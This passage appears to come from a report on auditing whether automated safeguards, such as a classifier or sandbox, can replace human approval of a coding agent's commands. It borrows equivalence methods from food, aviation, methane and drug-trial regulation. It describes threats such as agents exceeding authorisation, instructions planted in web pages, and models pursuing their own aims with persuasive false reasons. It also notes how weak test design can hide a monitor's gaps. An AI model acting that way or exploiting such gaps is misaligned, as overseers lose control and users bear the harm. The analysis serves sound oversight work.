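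A weakness of this procedure is that the importing country is also the judge, and its own farmers and food companies may prefer less competition. According to Codex Alimentarius, the drafting committee discussed at length how to resolve disagreements over a judgement, then left the matter out of the guidelines. It also deleted a reference to reaching agreement as the purpose of the dialogue about the basis of comparison. An exporter may therefore be judged on a basis it considers unfair. In AI audits, the bias will more often be towards accepting the substitute, because the company usually pays the auditor and wants approval.

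Under the guidelines, a country can ask for a judgement on its inspection programme, or on the laws and laboratories behind it, as well as on individual treatments. This makes sense because ultraviolet lamps weaken with age, so the treatment depends on a system for replacing them. Similarly, auditors can learn little from a classifier's test score about whether the company updates the classifier when the agent gets a new tool.

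Governments also have practical reasons to rely on each other's systems. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once said that food arrived in about 1.5 million customs entries a year, while it could do only limited inspections of foreign plants. The Codex method is still in use. BAFS's *Judgment of Equivalence of Food Inspection and Certification Systems* (2025), a Philippine national standard, follows it, and Leprêtre reports that the Codex committee has been working to consolidate its texts on equivalence.

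### Aviation: naming what makes up for the difference

Before an aircraft design can enter service in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that it meets the airworthiness rules. Under 14 CFR 21.21, a design may fall short of a particular rule if "factors that provide an equivalent level of safety" compensate for the shortfall. An FAA memorandum on a finding of equivalent safety typically identifies the rule the design does not literally meet, describes the compensating features, and explains why they provide equal safety.

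Landing at high-elevation airports is one example. US rules require an airliner's pressurisation system to keep the cabin air no thinner than the air at 8,000 feet in normal flight. A warning must alert the crew if the cabin air becomes thinner than at a set altitude, usually 10,000 feet. But some airports are above 10,000 feet, and the cabin pressure must match the pressure outside before anyone can open the doors. An aircraft landing at one of these airports would break the 8,000-foot limit and set off a warning of lost pressure when nothing was wrong.

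A manufacturer could have the system raise the warning limit for take-offs and landings at such airports. That solves the false alarm, but the crew might then get a later warning of a real loss of pressure, so other measures have to make up for the delay. For example, the system might show the pilots which limit is active and return to the normal one automatically during the climb, and a procedure might have the pilots wear oxygen masks until the normal limit is restored. Each measure addresses a particular part of the added danger, so an FAA engineer can examine them one at a time.

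According to the aviation news outlet AIN, the FAA made a separate equivalent-safety finding each time a manufacturer sought approval for a pressurisation system at airports at or above 8,000 feet. For airports at or above 14,000 feet, it also granted exemptions from the rule on automatic release of oxygen masks. It then proposed changing the rules to end this repetitive work. An exemption excuses the applicant from a rule, whereas an equivalent-safety finding is a way of satisfying it. The standard can be similar, though, since the FAA invites petitioners in its *Petition For Exemption Guide* to offer safety "at least equal to that provided by the rule".

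An auditor can use the memorandum's structure for the coding agent, listing each thing lost with the human approver beside what replaces it. The approver could open a script before allowing it, so the company might give the classifier the script's full contents. The approver could notice that the agent had misunderstood the task, so the engineer might get a summary of the agent's plan before work begins. Someone was responsible for each action, so the company might make a named manager responsible for the classifier's decisions. If the company has no replacement for one of these losses, the auditor has found a gap that an average catch rate would not show.

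The auditor doesn't have the kind of knowledge that informed the FAA's judgement. Doctors and engineers know roughly how long a pilot can think clearly at a given altitude, so they can estimate whether a later warning still leaves enough time to respond. Nobody has comparable data on how much harm an AI agent does before an engineer notices that it has gone wrong.

Applicants can sometimes use an existing alternative instead of inventing their own. The FAA's *List of Part 25 Rules with ARAC Recommendations* identifies rules for large aircraft where an advisory committee's recommendations can support a request for an equivalent-safety finding, including rules on lightning protection and some cargo compartments. A similar list for AI would let a small company start from a substitute that experts had already examined, but the auditor would still have to check that the substitute suited the company's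 agent.

US aviation authorities require stronger proof in some areas. For commercial space launches, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Equivalent level of safety* requires an applicant to demonstrate equivalence "clearly and convincingly". It also excludes some provisions from substitution, including the main limits on risk to the public. An operator can therefore propose a different safety measure, but cannot use an equivalence claim to change those limits.

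The FAA can also let an airline gather the missing evidence in stages. VTTI, a transport research institute at Virginia Tech, describes how this works for airlines that want an alternative to the rules on pilots' flying and duty hours. The airline first submits a safety case, a structured argument that the new schedule is safe enough, using earlier data or modelling. If the FAA agrees that the operation is safe enough for a trial, it grants an exemption so the airline can collect data under agreed limits. The FAA then analyses those data before deciding whether the alternative is at least as good as the normal rules.

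This approach suits the coding agent well. The company could let the classifier decide which commands to allow for a few engineers working on code with no customer data, and have people review the allowed commands at the end of each day. The customer would accept a small, temporary risk in return for evidence that no staged test can give. The customer and the company should agree beforehand on what would end the trial, because by then the company will have stopped paying for approvers and will not want them back.

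### Methane: comparing whole programmes by simulation

Oil and gas companies have to search their sites for methane leaks. They usually send someone to check each piece of equipment with an infrared camera. An aircraft with a sensor misses more small leaks, but it can visit many sites in a day. The camera would do better if a regulator compared the two methods leak by leak, but the aircraft might do better if the regulator compared the total gas that escapes in a year, because frequent flights find the large leaks sooner.

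*A methane emissions reduction equivalence framework for alternative leak detection and repair programs* (Fox et al., 2019) proposes comparing programs by their total emissions. Its five-stage framework uses controlled tests to show which leaks a sensor can find. A computer simulation then creates leaks of various sizes at imaginary sites, applies each survey method on its schedule, and adds up the gas that escapes before repair. Field trials check whether the results hold at real sites.

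The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 2024 methane rule similarly lets a company make up for a less sensitive sensor by using it more often. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Table 2 to Subpart OOOOb of Part 60* lists how often a company must screen new sites that would otherwise need checks such as two camera surveys a year. The company must screen twice a year if its technology can detect leaks of 1 kilogram an hour, and three times a year if it can only detect leaks of 2 kilograms an hour.

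A simplified calculation shows why this can work. Suppose that leaks begin at random times, that each survey finds every leak above the sensor's threshold, and that the company repairs those leaks at once. A detectable leak then lasts half the interval between surveys on average. Let *T* be that interval in months, *L* the number of months that an undetectable leak lasts, and *s* the share of all leakage that comes from leaks above the threshold. The average duration of leakage, counting larger leaks more heavily, is

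*D* = *s* × *T*/2 + (1 − *s*) × *L*.

With invented values, let *L* be 12 months and suppose that leaks above 1 kilogram an hour make up 80% of the leakage. Two surveys a year give *D* = 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.8 months. Three surveys a year with the 2-kilogram sensor give *D* = 2*s* + 12(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of leakage from leaks above 2 kilograms an hour. The programmes are equivalent if *s* is 72%, because *D* is then also 4.8 months. But at a site with more medium-sized leaks, where *s* is only 60%, *D* rises to 6 months and 25% more gas escapes. The trade-off depends on the distribution of leak sizes as well as on the sensor.

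EPA did this comparison once for everyone. EPA's *Oil and Gas Alternative Test Methods* describes how a technology supplier applies for approval of its method. A company using an approved method looks up its screening frequency in the table, so it doesn't have to run its own simulation. Two companies with the same sensor and the same type of site get the same frequency, a consistency that the payment-card procedure can't ensure.

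The rule's future is less certain. Sowecke, Lee and Self (2026) confirmed in *Clean Air Act Pulse Check* that it was still in effect at the end of August 2026. EPA (2026) had issued a guideline in June for applicants with new detection methods. EPA's *2026 Actions to Reduce Burden on the Oil and Natural Gas Industry* lists technical changes, mainly about flaring, that became final in April, and a much broader proposal of 27 October. Comments on that proposal are open until 18 December, according to Inquisitr's *EPA adds 2 days to comment window on methane emissions proposal* (2026).

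EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that the proposal would divide well sites into categories, each with its own standards, based on either how much they produce or what type of resource they tap. EPA would also end a programme in which certified third parties report very large leaks. If the ordinary survey requirement changes for some sites, a substitute for it may need a new comparison even though the sensor works as well as before.

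The lesson for the coding agent is to compare the total number of dangerous commands each arrangement stops. Suppose the agent proposes 100 dangerous commands, and the company's rules send 60 to a human approver because the other 40 look routine. An approver who stops 80% of those 60 stops 48. A classifier that reads every command and stops 55% of the dangerous ones stops 55. Someone who tested both only on the 60 commands sent to the approver might well conclude that the approver was better.

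The trade between sensitivity and frequency carries over less well to AI safeguards. It works for methane because a leak continues until someone repairs it, so a later survey can still prevent most of the damage. A later check on an AI agent can find a security hole that the agent left in code, perhaps before anyone exploits it, but it can't retrieve a customer list that the agent has sent to a stranger.

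### Which parts an AI auditor can use

| | Payment cards (customized approach) | Food | Aircraft design | Methane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The substitute with a written objective and the security of the original requirement | The effect of two measures, on a basis that the importing country states | A design that misses a rule, plus compensating features, with a design that meets it | Total emissions under two survey programmes |
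| Burden of proof | The company | The exporting country | The manufacturer | The technology supplier, for what its method can detect |
| Evidence | The company's documents and tests, plus the assessor's new tests | Scientific data, inspections and past experience | Engineering analysis and tests | Sensor tests and simulation |
| Decision-maker | An independent assessor | The importing country | The FAA | EPA, through its approvals and the table |
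| When the decision lapses | The company needs a new assessment every year | No fixed date, but significant changes can prompt a review | No fixed date, but the finding covers only the design in question | No fixed date for the table, which lasts until EPA changes the rule |

An auditor could adopt most of the division of labour now. The customer would state the purpose of human approval and the criterion for judging a substitute, the company would test its classifier and list what compensates for each loss, and an assessor who had no part in the design would write new tests. Nobody would need to know how often coding agents cause harm, but the customer would have to take part, and one who bought a standard product may have neither the time nor the expertise.

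The calculations are harder to apply to AI safeguards. A food laboratory can add a known number of bacteria to juice, and methane researchers have surveyed enough sites to estimate how large leaks tend to be. To simulate the coding agent, a company would need to know how many dangerous commands the agent proposes in ordinary work, what kinds they are, and how long their effects last. Hardly anyone has published such figures. Before a company replaces its human approvers, it could begin to collect these figures by recording every command the approvers refuse and their reason.

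The procedures also don't set a limit in advance on how much worse a substitute may perform and still count as equivalent, although researchers do this in some drug trials ("Comparing two safeguards on the same cases" explains how). An FAA engineer judging one warning system on one type of aircraft can perhaps manage without such a limit, but an auditor needs one to decide whether stopping 75 dangerous commands is close enough to stopping 80.

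## Fixing the control objective and the baseline

Before testing a substitute, an auditor has to settle what the prescribed control was for and how well it worked. These two choices often decide the outcome. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 34 people without software backgrounds to allow or refuse every action of a simulated assistant during an imaginary day of travel. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond the task. One was an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed. For that call, approval failed 88% of the time if its purpose is to keep the assistant within its task, but never failed if its purpose is to ensure that nothing happens without the user's consent.

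### What human approval does

Rule-makers who require a person in an automated process rarely say what that person is there to do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that nobody can assess whether the requirement works unless the role is stated. They describe nine possible roles, including correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, bearing responsibility, slowing a system down and protecting jobs. One person often fills several roles, and some roles have nothing to do with accuracy.

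An auditor can start with the text of the rule and then list what each affected party would lose if the approval stopped. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) describes any control by seven elements, which the auditor can use to check that list for gaps: who acts, the type of action, what it affects, the condition for allowing it, the decision, the record that remains, and the person who answers for it. Under human approval, the condition is that a person has agreed, the record names that person, and that person is answerable. Replacing the person with a classifier changes all three, even if the classifier stops the same commands.

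For the coding agent, approval does at least five things. The table shows how two substitutes, a classifier and a sandbox, compare. The classifier is modelled on auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Claude Code's sandbox isolates commands from the network and from the rest of the file system.

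| What human approval does | Classifier | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Stops dangerous actions | Partly reproduces this. It blocks commands it judges dangerous but does not check edits inside the project folder | Partly reproduces this. It blocks anything that crosses its boundary but allows damage inside it |
| Records consent | Loses this. It infers consent from the user's earlier messages | Loses this. The user accepts everything inside the boundary at once |
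| Makes someone answerable for each action | Loses this, unless the company names someone | Loses this, though whoever set the boundary can answer for it |
| Slows the agent down | Mostly loses this. The agent stops for a person only after repeated blocks | Loses this inside the boundary |
| May catch dangers nobody listed | Partly reproduces this. It can judge an unfamiliar command, but written rules guide it | Reproduces this for dangers that need access beyond the boundary |
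| *What the substitute adds* | It does not get tired | It works even if nobody recognises the danger |

Consent affects which actions count as dangerous, so it is not only a matter of record-keeping. Overwriting a codebase's shared history is fine if the user wanted it and disastrous otherwise. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to have the shared history overwritten. Users also have reasons to want a record. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that they care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened.

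Auditors can easily overrate the accountability that human approval provides. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person can fairly be held responsible for a decision if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make it. A person without these is a "liability sponge", who absorbs the blame for a system they could not control. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly warns that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control. If an engineer has three seconds for each of 300 daily approvals, the auditor should give the approval little credit for accountability, and the classifier's lack of accountability should count little against it.

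Some of what a control does is a side effect. Regulators could require a person to approve each trade in order to slow down high-frequency trading, but a customer who requires approval of a coding agent's commands probably regards the delay as a drawback. The auditor should mark each function as a purpose or a side effect and give a reason, because a substitute has to reproduce only the purposes.

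### Which threats count

"Stops dangerous actions" is still too vague to test. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent can act dangerously, and safeguards handle some of them better than others.

- **Honest mistakes.** The agent misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by treating a shared database as a test copy. An approver who knows the company's systems might notice. The classifier has less to go on, because it does not see the results of the agent's searches. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.
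- **Actions beyond what the user authorised.** A user asks the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of the code, and it deletes the copies on the shared server too. The agent is trying to help, so nothing in its reasoning looks hostile.
- **Instructions planted by outsiders.** A web page contains hidden text that tells the agent to send passwords to a stranger. Anthropic keeps web pages and files away from the classifier, so such text cannot reach it directly.
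- **A model pursuing aims of its own.** Such a model might give a persuasive but false reason for a command. A human approver may read that reason and believe it, whereas Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what the classifier reads.

A sandbox imposes the same limits whatever the agent's reason, although an attacker can still use any connection that the sandbox leaves open.

The auditor should fix the list of threats before testing, because a company that chose them itself could test planted instructions, where its classifier may do well, and leave out honest mistakes. Anthropic designed its classifier mainly for mistakes and unauthorised actions, because it had examples of both, and wrote that it did not see models pursuing their own goals in practice. The auditor should still list that threat, because the company may replace the model behind its agent. If nobody can test the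 threat yet, the report can record it as untested.

Anthropic's list covers the agent's reasons, so it leaves out an engineer who deliberately uses the agent to cause harm. Requiring that engineer's approval offers no protection. A classifier might add a little protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, that the classifier is designed never to approve. But a determined engineer could still switch to another mode or run the command by hand.

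### When the rule states no objective

The customer's contract may require a person to approve each risky action without stating the purpose. The auditor then has to work out that purpose, and the drafting record is the best place to start. For a law, this includes its recitals, consultation papers and earlier drafts. For a contract, it might include emails from the negotiation, records of the incident that prompted the clause, and neighbouring clauses. If the approval clause is in a section on confidentiality, its main purpose was probably to prevent leaks. If the contract requires the company to log each approver's name, the customer presumably cared who was answerable.

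A good record also shows which alternatives the drafters rejected. A British law of 2024 requires the principles for approving self-driving cars to aim for safety at least equivalent to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on those principles, shows that this does not simply mean average drivers. It lists three separate standards that the law reform commissions had considered: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause accidents through their own fault, and an overall result safer than the average driver.

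If the drafting record doesn't state the rule's purpose, the auditor should ask the rule-maker, much as an exporting country asks the importing country under the Codex guidelines. It is best to get the answer in writing before anyone sees test results, because a customer who dislikes the classifier could otherwise choose a purpose that the results show it doesn't meet. Even an honest answer may describe what the customer wants now instead of what it wanted when it signed. If the answer conflicts with a clear drafting record, the record is usually better evidence of what the parties agreed.

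If nobody can or will answer, the auditor can keep every plausible purpose on the list and state in the decision which ones are assumptions. This may make the claim impossible to grant, for instance if one plausible purpose is that a person decides on every action. The company's remedy is then to ask the customer to change the contract.

The company that wants the substitute should never define the objective alone, because even an honest company will tend to favour the purpose that its classifier serves best. Koch proposes asking whether a control preserves the meaning of the original objective or has narrowed it into "a misleading heuristic". The company knows its own system best, so it can reasonably write the first draft, as long as someone else has the power to add to it.

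### Three possible baselines

Once the objective is clear, the auditor has to decide what level of protection to compare the substitute with. In the earlier invented example, suppose careful approvers would stop 80 of every 100 dangerous commands, but the company's actual approvers are tired and busy and stop only 30. The classifier stops 75. With no control, every dangerous command runs. The classifier is therefore slightly worse than approval as the rule intends it, but far better than either approval as the company practises it or no control.

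Anthropic's two articles on auto mode show how much the baseline matters. The engineering post reports that the classifier missed 17% of a small set of real dangerous actions. It describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all permission prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approved every action. The August 2026 article concludes that auto mode is at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". These findings are consistent because the baselines differ. The later article still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

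Having no control is a realistic alternative for some users, since Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Comparing a classifier with no control can show that the classifier is useful, but it cannot support an equivalence claim, because almost any safeguard is better than none and the rule did not allow users to go without one.

Older rules support comparing a different safeguard with approval as it was intended to work. The US workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, lets an employer use a different method permanently if the employer proves that its workplace will be at least as safe as one that follows the standard. Oregon's version, in Public.Law's *ORS 654.056*, refers to the conditions "which would prevail if the employer complied". Under that wording, a factory that had always ignored a rule on machine guards could not use its own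 injury record as the baseline.

A baseline of poor practice also rewards neglect, because a company that overloads its approvers or never trains them gets an easier target. A classifier that passes there could fail at a more careful company. The Department for Transport's draft avoids this problem for cars by saying that any human data used for comparison should represent drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey traffic rules. It notes that "average" drivers include distracted and intoxicated ones.

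On the other hand, a control gives no protection if it works only on paper. If the auditor rejects the classifier because careful approvers would stop five more commands, and the company goes back to its real approvers, another 45 dangerous commands will run. *The Equivalent Zone*, the FAIR Institute's guide to defending substitute controls in security audits, distinguishes the protection a control is designed to give from the protection it delivers, and argues that a company needs the protection delivered. The wording of the older rules is also less helpful than it looks. An employer that complies with a rule on machine guards gets a guard, which protects workers almost automatically. But a company whose engineers click "approve" without reading may be complying with a rule that requires approval, so the conditions that would prevail under compliance could be very poor.

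There is good evidence that approval often works badly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, participants tested the agent's work, but not in the ways that would have revealed its hidden defects. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found many more defects on some tasks than on others.

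It is harder to say exactly how badly approval works. In Anthropic's study, 13.6% of paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command, against 89% for the classifier. In a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players caught about two thirds of the threats. Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. The game warned its players about threats, and about a third of the commands they saw were dangerous. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, did not know what the study was measuring, and each saw only one dangerous command. An auditor who wants a figure for approval as people actually perform it needs results from people working under conditions like the company's.

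### Reporting both comparisons

The auditor can report how the substitute compares with both approval as intended and approval as performed. In the invented example, the classifier stops five fewer of every 100 dangerous commands than careful approvers would, and 45 more than the company's own approvers do. These comparisons show that the classifier would probably reduce harm, but that the company could do slightly better by fixing its approvals.

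The auditor should name the baseline that will decide the result before testing. Otherwise, each side may quote the number it likes and the auditor may never decide. Approval as intended seems the better default, because "equivalent" refers to what the rule requires and the company shouldn't benefit from having carried out approval badly. If the rule-maker would accept an improvement on current practice, it can say so openly and grant an exception, which lets the company use the classifier without anyone calling it equivalent.

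A more serious objection is that the careful approver may not exist. Someone who reads every command attentively for ten minutes will not do so all day. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some dangers are also hard for even an attentive approver to see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. In the browser game, the threat players missed most often was a harmless-looking command, "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project file contains. Players approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the game displayed the suspicious script just above the prompt.

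This is a good reason to measure careful approval instead of assuming that it is perfect. The company, or preferably an industry body, could recruit experienced engineers, let them open files, and give them no more prompts a day than they can read properly. Dangerous commands should be as rare in the test as they are in real work. According to the Department for Transport, Dutch officials are considering something similar for automated lane-keeping, defining a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. If careful engineers stop only 50 of 100 dangerous commands, the baseline is 50 and the classifier passes easily. Following the rule properly can be expensive. If one engineer can read only 60 prompts a day and the agent produces 300, the company would need five engineers.

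Measuring two groups of people costs more than measuring one, and small companies may not be able to afford it. They could use a published figure for careful approvers, provided that it comes from similar work. The figure for approval as performed needs different precautions, because a company could let its approvals deteriorate before the test. It should come from a period before the company proposed the substitute. (Baselines can also slip through a series of approved substitutes, as "How weaker substitutes come to be accepted" explains.)

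Neither comparison works well as a single average. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, has pointed out that overall comparisons between self-driving cars and human drivers can hide differences in experience, impairment and conditions. With the coding agent, the engineers who approve most carefully may be the ones with access to customer data. If the classifier replaces them too, the company's average can improve while its most sensitive systems lose protection. The auditor should therefore report results separately for the most sensitive work.

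The company can also keep human approval for that work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who uses auto mode for most tasks but approves actions himself when the agent reviews other people's code. Nuro's engineers also ban the most dangerous commands in their settings. If the software company divided its work this way, it would need an equivalence determination only for the commands it hands to the classifier.

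## Comparing two safeguards on the same cases

Once the auditor has fixed the objective and the baseline, they need to test both safeguards on the same dangerous commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, stopped 90.3% of a set of invented actions that went too far. Anthropic's classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in a different test. These similar rates don't show that the two safeguards are equally effective, because one set of commands may have been much easier than the other.

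OpenAI's figure cannot show equivalence with human approval either, because no people judged the same actions. Its reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had already approved. If a user had carelessly approved something dangerous, the reviewer's approval of it would still have counted as correct.

Drug regulators deal with a similar problem when a company compares a new drug with an established one. They use a non-inferiority test to check whether the new drug is worse by less than a stated margin.

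### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose human approvers stop 36 of 40 dangerous commands, and a classifier stops 30 of another 40 like them. An ordinary significance test calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least this large if the two were equally good. Here it is about 8% of the time, which is above the customary 5% threshold. A company could therefore truthfully report that it found no significant difference, even though the classifier missed ten commands and the approvers missed four. The fewer cases a company tests, the more likely it is to find no significant difference.

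A confidence interval gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The usual method produces a range that contains the true difference about 95% of the time. In this example, the classifier's miss rate could be anywhere from 1 percentage point lower than the approvers' to 31 points higher. Even if both had stopped 36 of 40, the classifier's miss rate could still be up to 13 points higher.

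A difference that isn't statistically significant can support a claim of "no worse", but only if the confidence interval rules out a meaningful decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim analysis of a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 with the standard two readings. The difference just missed significance, and the trial's report treated it as evidence that detection had not declined. That was reasonable because the confidence interval for the ratio of the two detection rates ran from 1.0 to 1.5, which almost ruled out a decline.

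### The hypotheses and the decision

FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) sets out the test. It starts by assuming that the new treatment is unacceptably worse, and the data have to overturn that assumption. For safeguards, let *s* be the substitute's miss rate, *b* the baseline's miss rate, and *M* the margin. The two hypotheses are

H₀: *s* − *b* ≥ *M* (the substitute is worse by the margin or more)

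H₁: *s* − *b* < *M* (it is worse by less than the margin, or not worse at all).

The auditor calculates a 95% confidence interval for *s* − *b* and accepts the substitute only if the upper end is below *M*. A substitute that is worse by exactly the margin then has about a 2.5% chance of passing. With a margin of 5 points, the possible results look like this:

| 95% interval for the substitute's extra misses | Result |
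|---|---|
| −7 to −1 points | Passes, and misses fewer than the baseline |
| −2 to 3 points | Passes |
| 1 to 4 points | Passes, though it is slightly worse |
| −6 to 8 points | Does not pass, but may be good enough |
| 6 to 12 points | Does not pass, and is worse by more than the margin |

The third row is a difficult case for a rule that requires a substitute to be "at least equivalent", because the substitute is a little worse according to the data. The FDA warns that a successful non-inferiority trial rarely justifies calling two drugs equivalent. Researchers usually run such a trial to show that the new drug works at all, when giving patients a placebo would be unethical.

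The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires the whole interval to lie within the margin on both sides for a claim of equivalence. An auditor can ignore the side on which the substitute is better, because fewer misses are not a problem. But the margin has to be small enough that the customer would consider a loss of that size negligible.

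### Setting the margin on misses

The margin must be smaller than the whole benefit of the baseline. The FDA gives the example of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials together showed that it cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, though the true benefit could plausibly have been as low as 2.1 points. The FDA decided that a new drug had to keep at least half of those 2.1 points, so the margin was 1.05 points. A trial of another drug, reteplase, ruled out a death rate that much higher than streptokinase's, and the FDA approved it.

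The same limit applies to safeguards. The paid testers in Anthropic's study caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If an auditor used them as the baseline with a margin of 20 percentage points, a company could remove human approval, put nothing in its place and still pass.

Below that limit, the choice of margin depends on how much extra harm is acceptable. The European Medicines Agency asks for a clinical reason, based on what the loss would mean for patients, and rejects a margin that a company picks because its trial is big enough to meet it. An auditor can ask the customer for a similar reason.

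A small fall in the catch rate can double the number of misses, so it helps to discuss the margin in terms of misses. If the agent proposes 400 dangerous commands a year, a safeguard that catches 95% misses 20, and one that catches 90% misses 40. A customer can more easily decide whether 20 extra missed commands a year is acceptable than whether a drop of 5 percentage points is.

The same 5-point loss multiplies misses by six if the baseline catches 99% of dangerous commands, but raises them by only a quarter if it catches 80%. The auditor can avoid this inconsistency by setting the margin as a ratio, for example by allowing the substitute to miss at most 1.25 times as many dangerous commands as the baseline. The FDA notes that ratios can be more stable than absolute differences when the underlying rate of events varies between groups.

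Regulators differ on whether other advantages justify a wider margin. The FDA says they may if the trial shows that the new drug has an important advantage, such as better safety. The European Medicines Agency would not let a company widen the margin in advance because of expected advantages, but it would consider proven ones in its final decision. The European position suits an audit better because the classifier's main advantage, speed, benefits the company, while the customer bears much of the risk from extra misses.

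### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the auditor gives each safeguard its own set of *n* dangerous commands. For a test with a 2.5% error rate and an 80% chance of passing a substitute that deserves to pass, the usual approximation is

*n* = 7.85 × [*s*(1 − *s*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*M* − (*s* − *b*))².

The 7.85 comes from the two probabilities and is (1.96 + 0.84)², calculated before rounding 1.96 and 0.84. If both safeguards really catch 90%, *s* and *b* are both 0.10. With a margin of 5 points, *n* is then 7.85 × 0.18 / 0.0025, or about 565 commands for each safeguard. Halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples this to about 2,260.

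A substitute that is slightly worse needs a larger test. In the earlier invented example, careful approvers stop 80 of every 100 dangerous commands and the classifier stops 75. The auditor would need about 1,090 commands for each safeguard with a margin of 10 points, but no number would be enough with a margin of 5 points, because the true difference equals that margin.

Testing a ratio takes even more cases, especially when both safeguards are good. Showing that the substitute misses less than 1.5 times as many commands as the original takes about 860 commands for each safeguard if both miss 10%, and about 9,450 if both miss 1%.

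The auditor can use fewer commands by testing both safeguards on the same ones. In this paired design, the difference between the safeguards depends only on the commands that one stops and the other misses. If the two are equally good and their results differ on 10% of commands, about 314 commands are enough for a 5-point margin.

Medical researchers have used a paired design to answer a question much like the auditor's. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that tested whether AI could replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. One radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (interval 1.00 to 1.09), and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (interval 0.93 to 1.04). Both arrangements met the trial's standard for non-inferiority. But AI alone might find up to 7% fewer cancers,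 so it would not have passed with a 5% margin.

### Whether the test can tell a good safeguard from a poor one

Two safeguards can get similar scores because both work or because the test cannot tell them apart. Test sensitivity, which drug researchers call assay sensitivity, is a test's ability to distinguish a working safeguard from a poor one. According to FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of an international guideline, two treatments also look similar if neither worked in the trial.

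Easy cases are probably the most common danger for an AI audit, because they can hide the difference between two safeguards. Suppose that on 100 difficult commands the approvers stop 90 and the classifier stops 70, so the classifier is clearly worse. Now the company adds 900 commands so blatant that both safeguards stop them all. The scores become 99% and 97%, and with 1,000 cases the classifier would comfortably pass with a 5-point margin. The classifier still misses three times as many commands as the approvers, which is another reason to set the margin on the ratio of misses.

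Careless work has a similar effect. It tends to hide differences, which makes it harder for a company to prove its point in an ordinary trial that looks for a difference but, as the FDA warns, can help the company pass a non-inferiority trial. For example, if whoever labels the test commands makes many random mistakes, the two safeguards' scores will move closer together. An auditor should therefore check a sample of the labels before looking at the scores.

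In drug trials, the best remedy is to add a third group that receives a placebo, but this is often unethical. An AI auditor has more freedom to add a weak comparison because nobody needs to run the staged commands. The third group could be a deliberately crude safeguard, such as a filter that blocks any command containing a word from a short list. If the filter scores nearly as well as the approvers and the classifier, the cases are too easy to support a claim of equivalence.

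The comparison must also be fair. The FDA warns that an established drug can look weak because patients received too low a dose. Human approval can also look weaker than it is if, for example, approvers see only the first line of a long script or have only a few seconds for each decision.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

In August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic published the fullest comparison so far of a classifier with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment where the agent asked them to approve its actions. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

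The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers rejected 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
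| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The difference in catch rates is (800 − 6) / 1,053, or 75.4 percentage points. For paired results, the standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance, is

√[806 − 794²/1,053] / 1,053 ≈ 0.0137,

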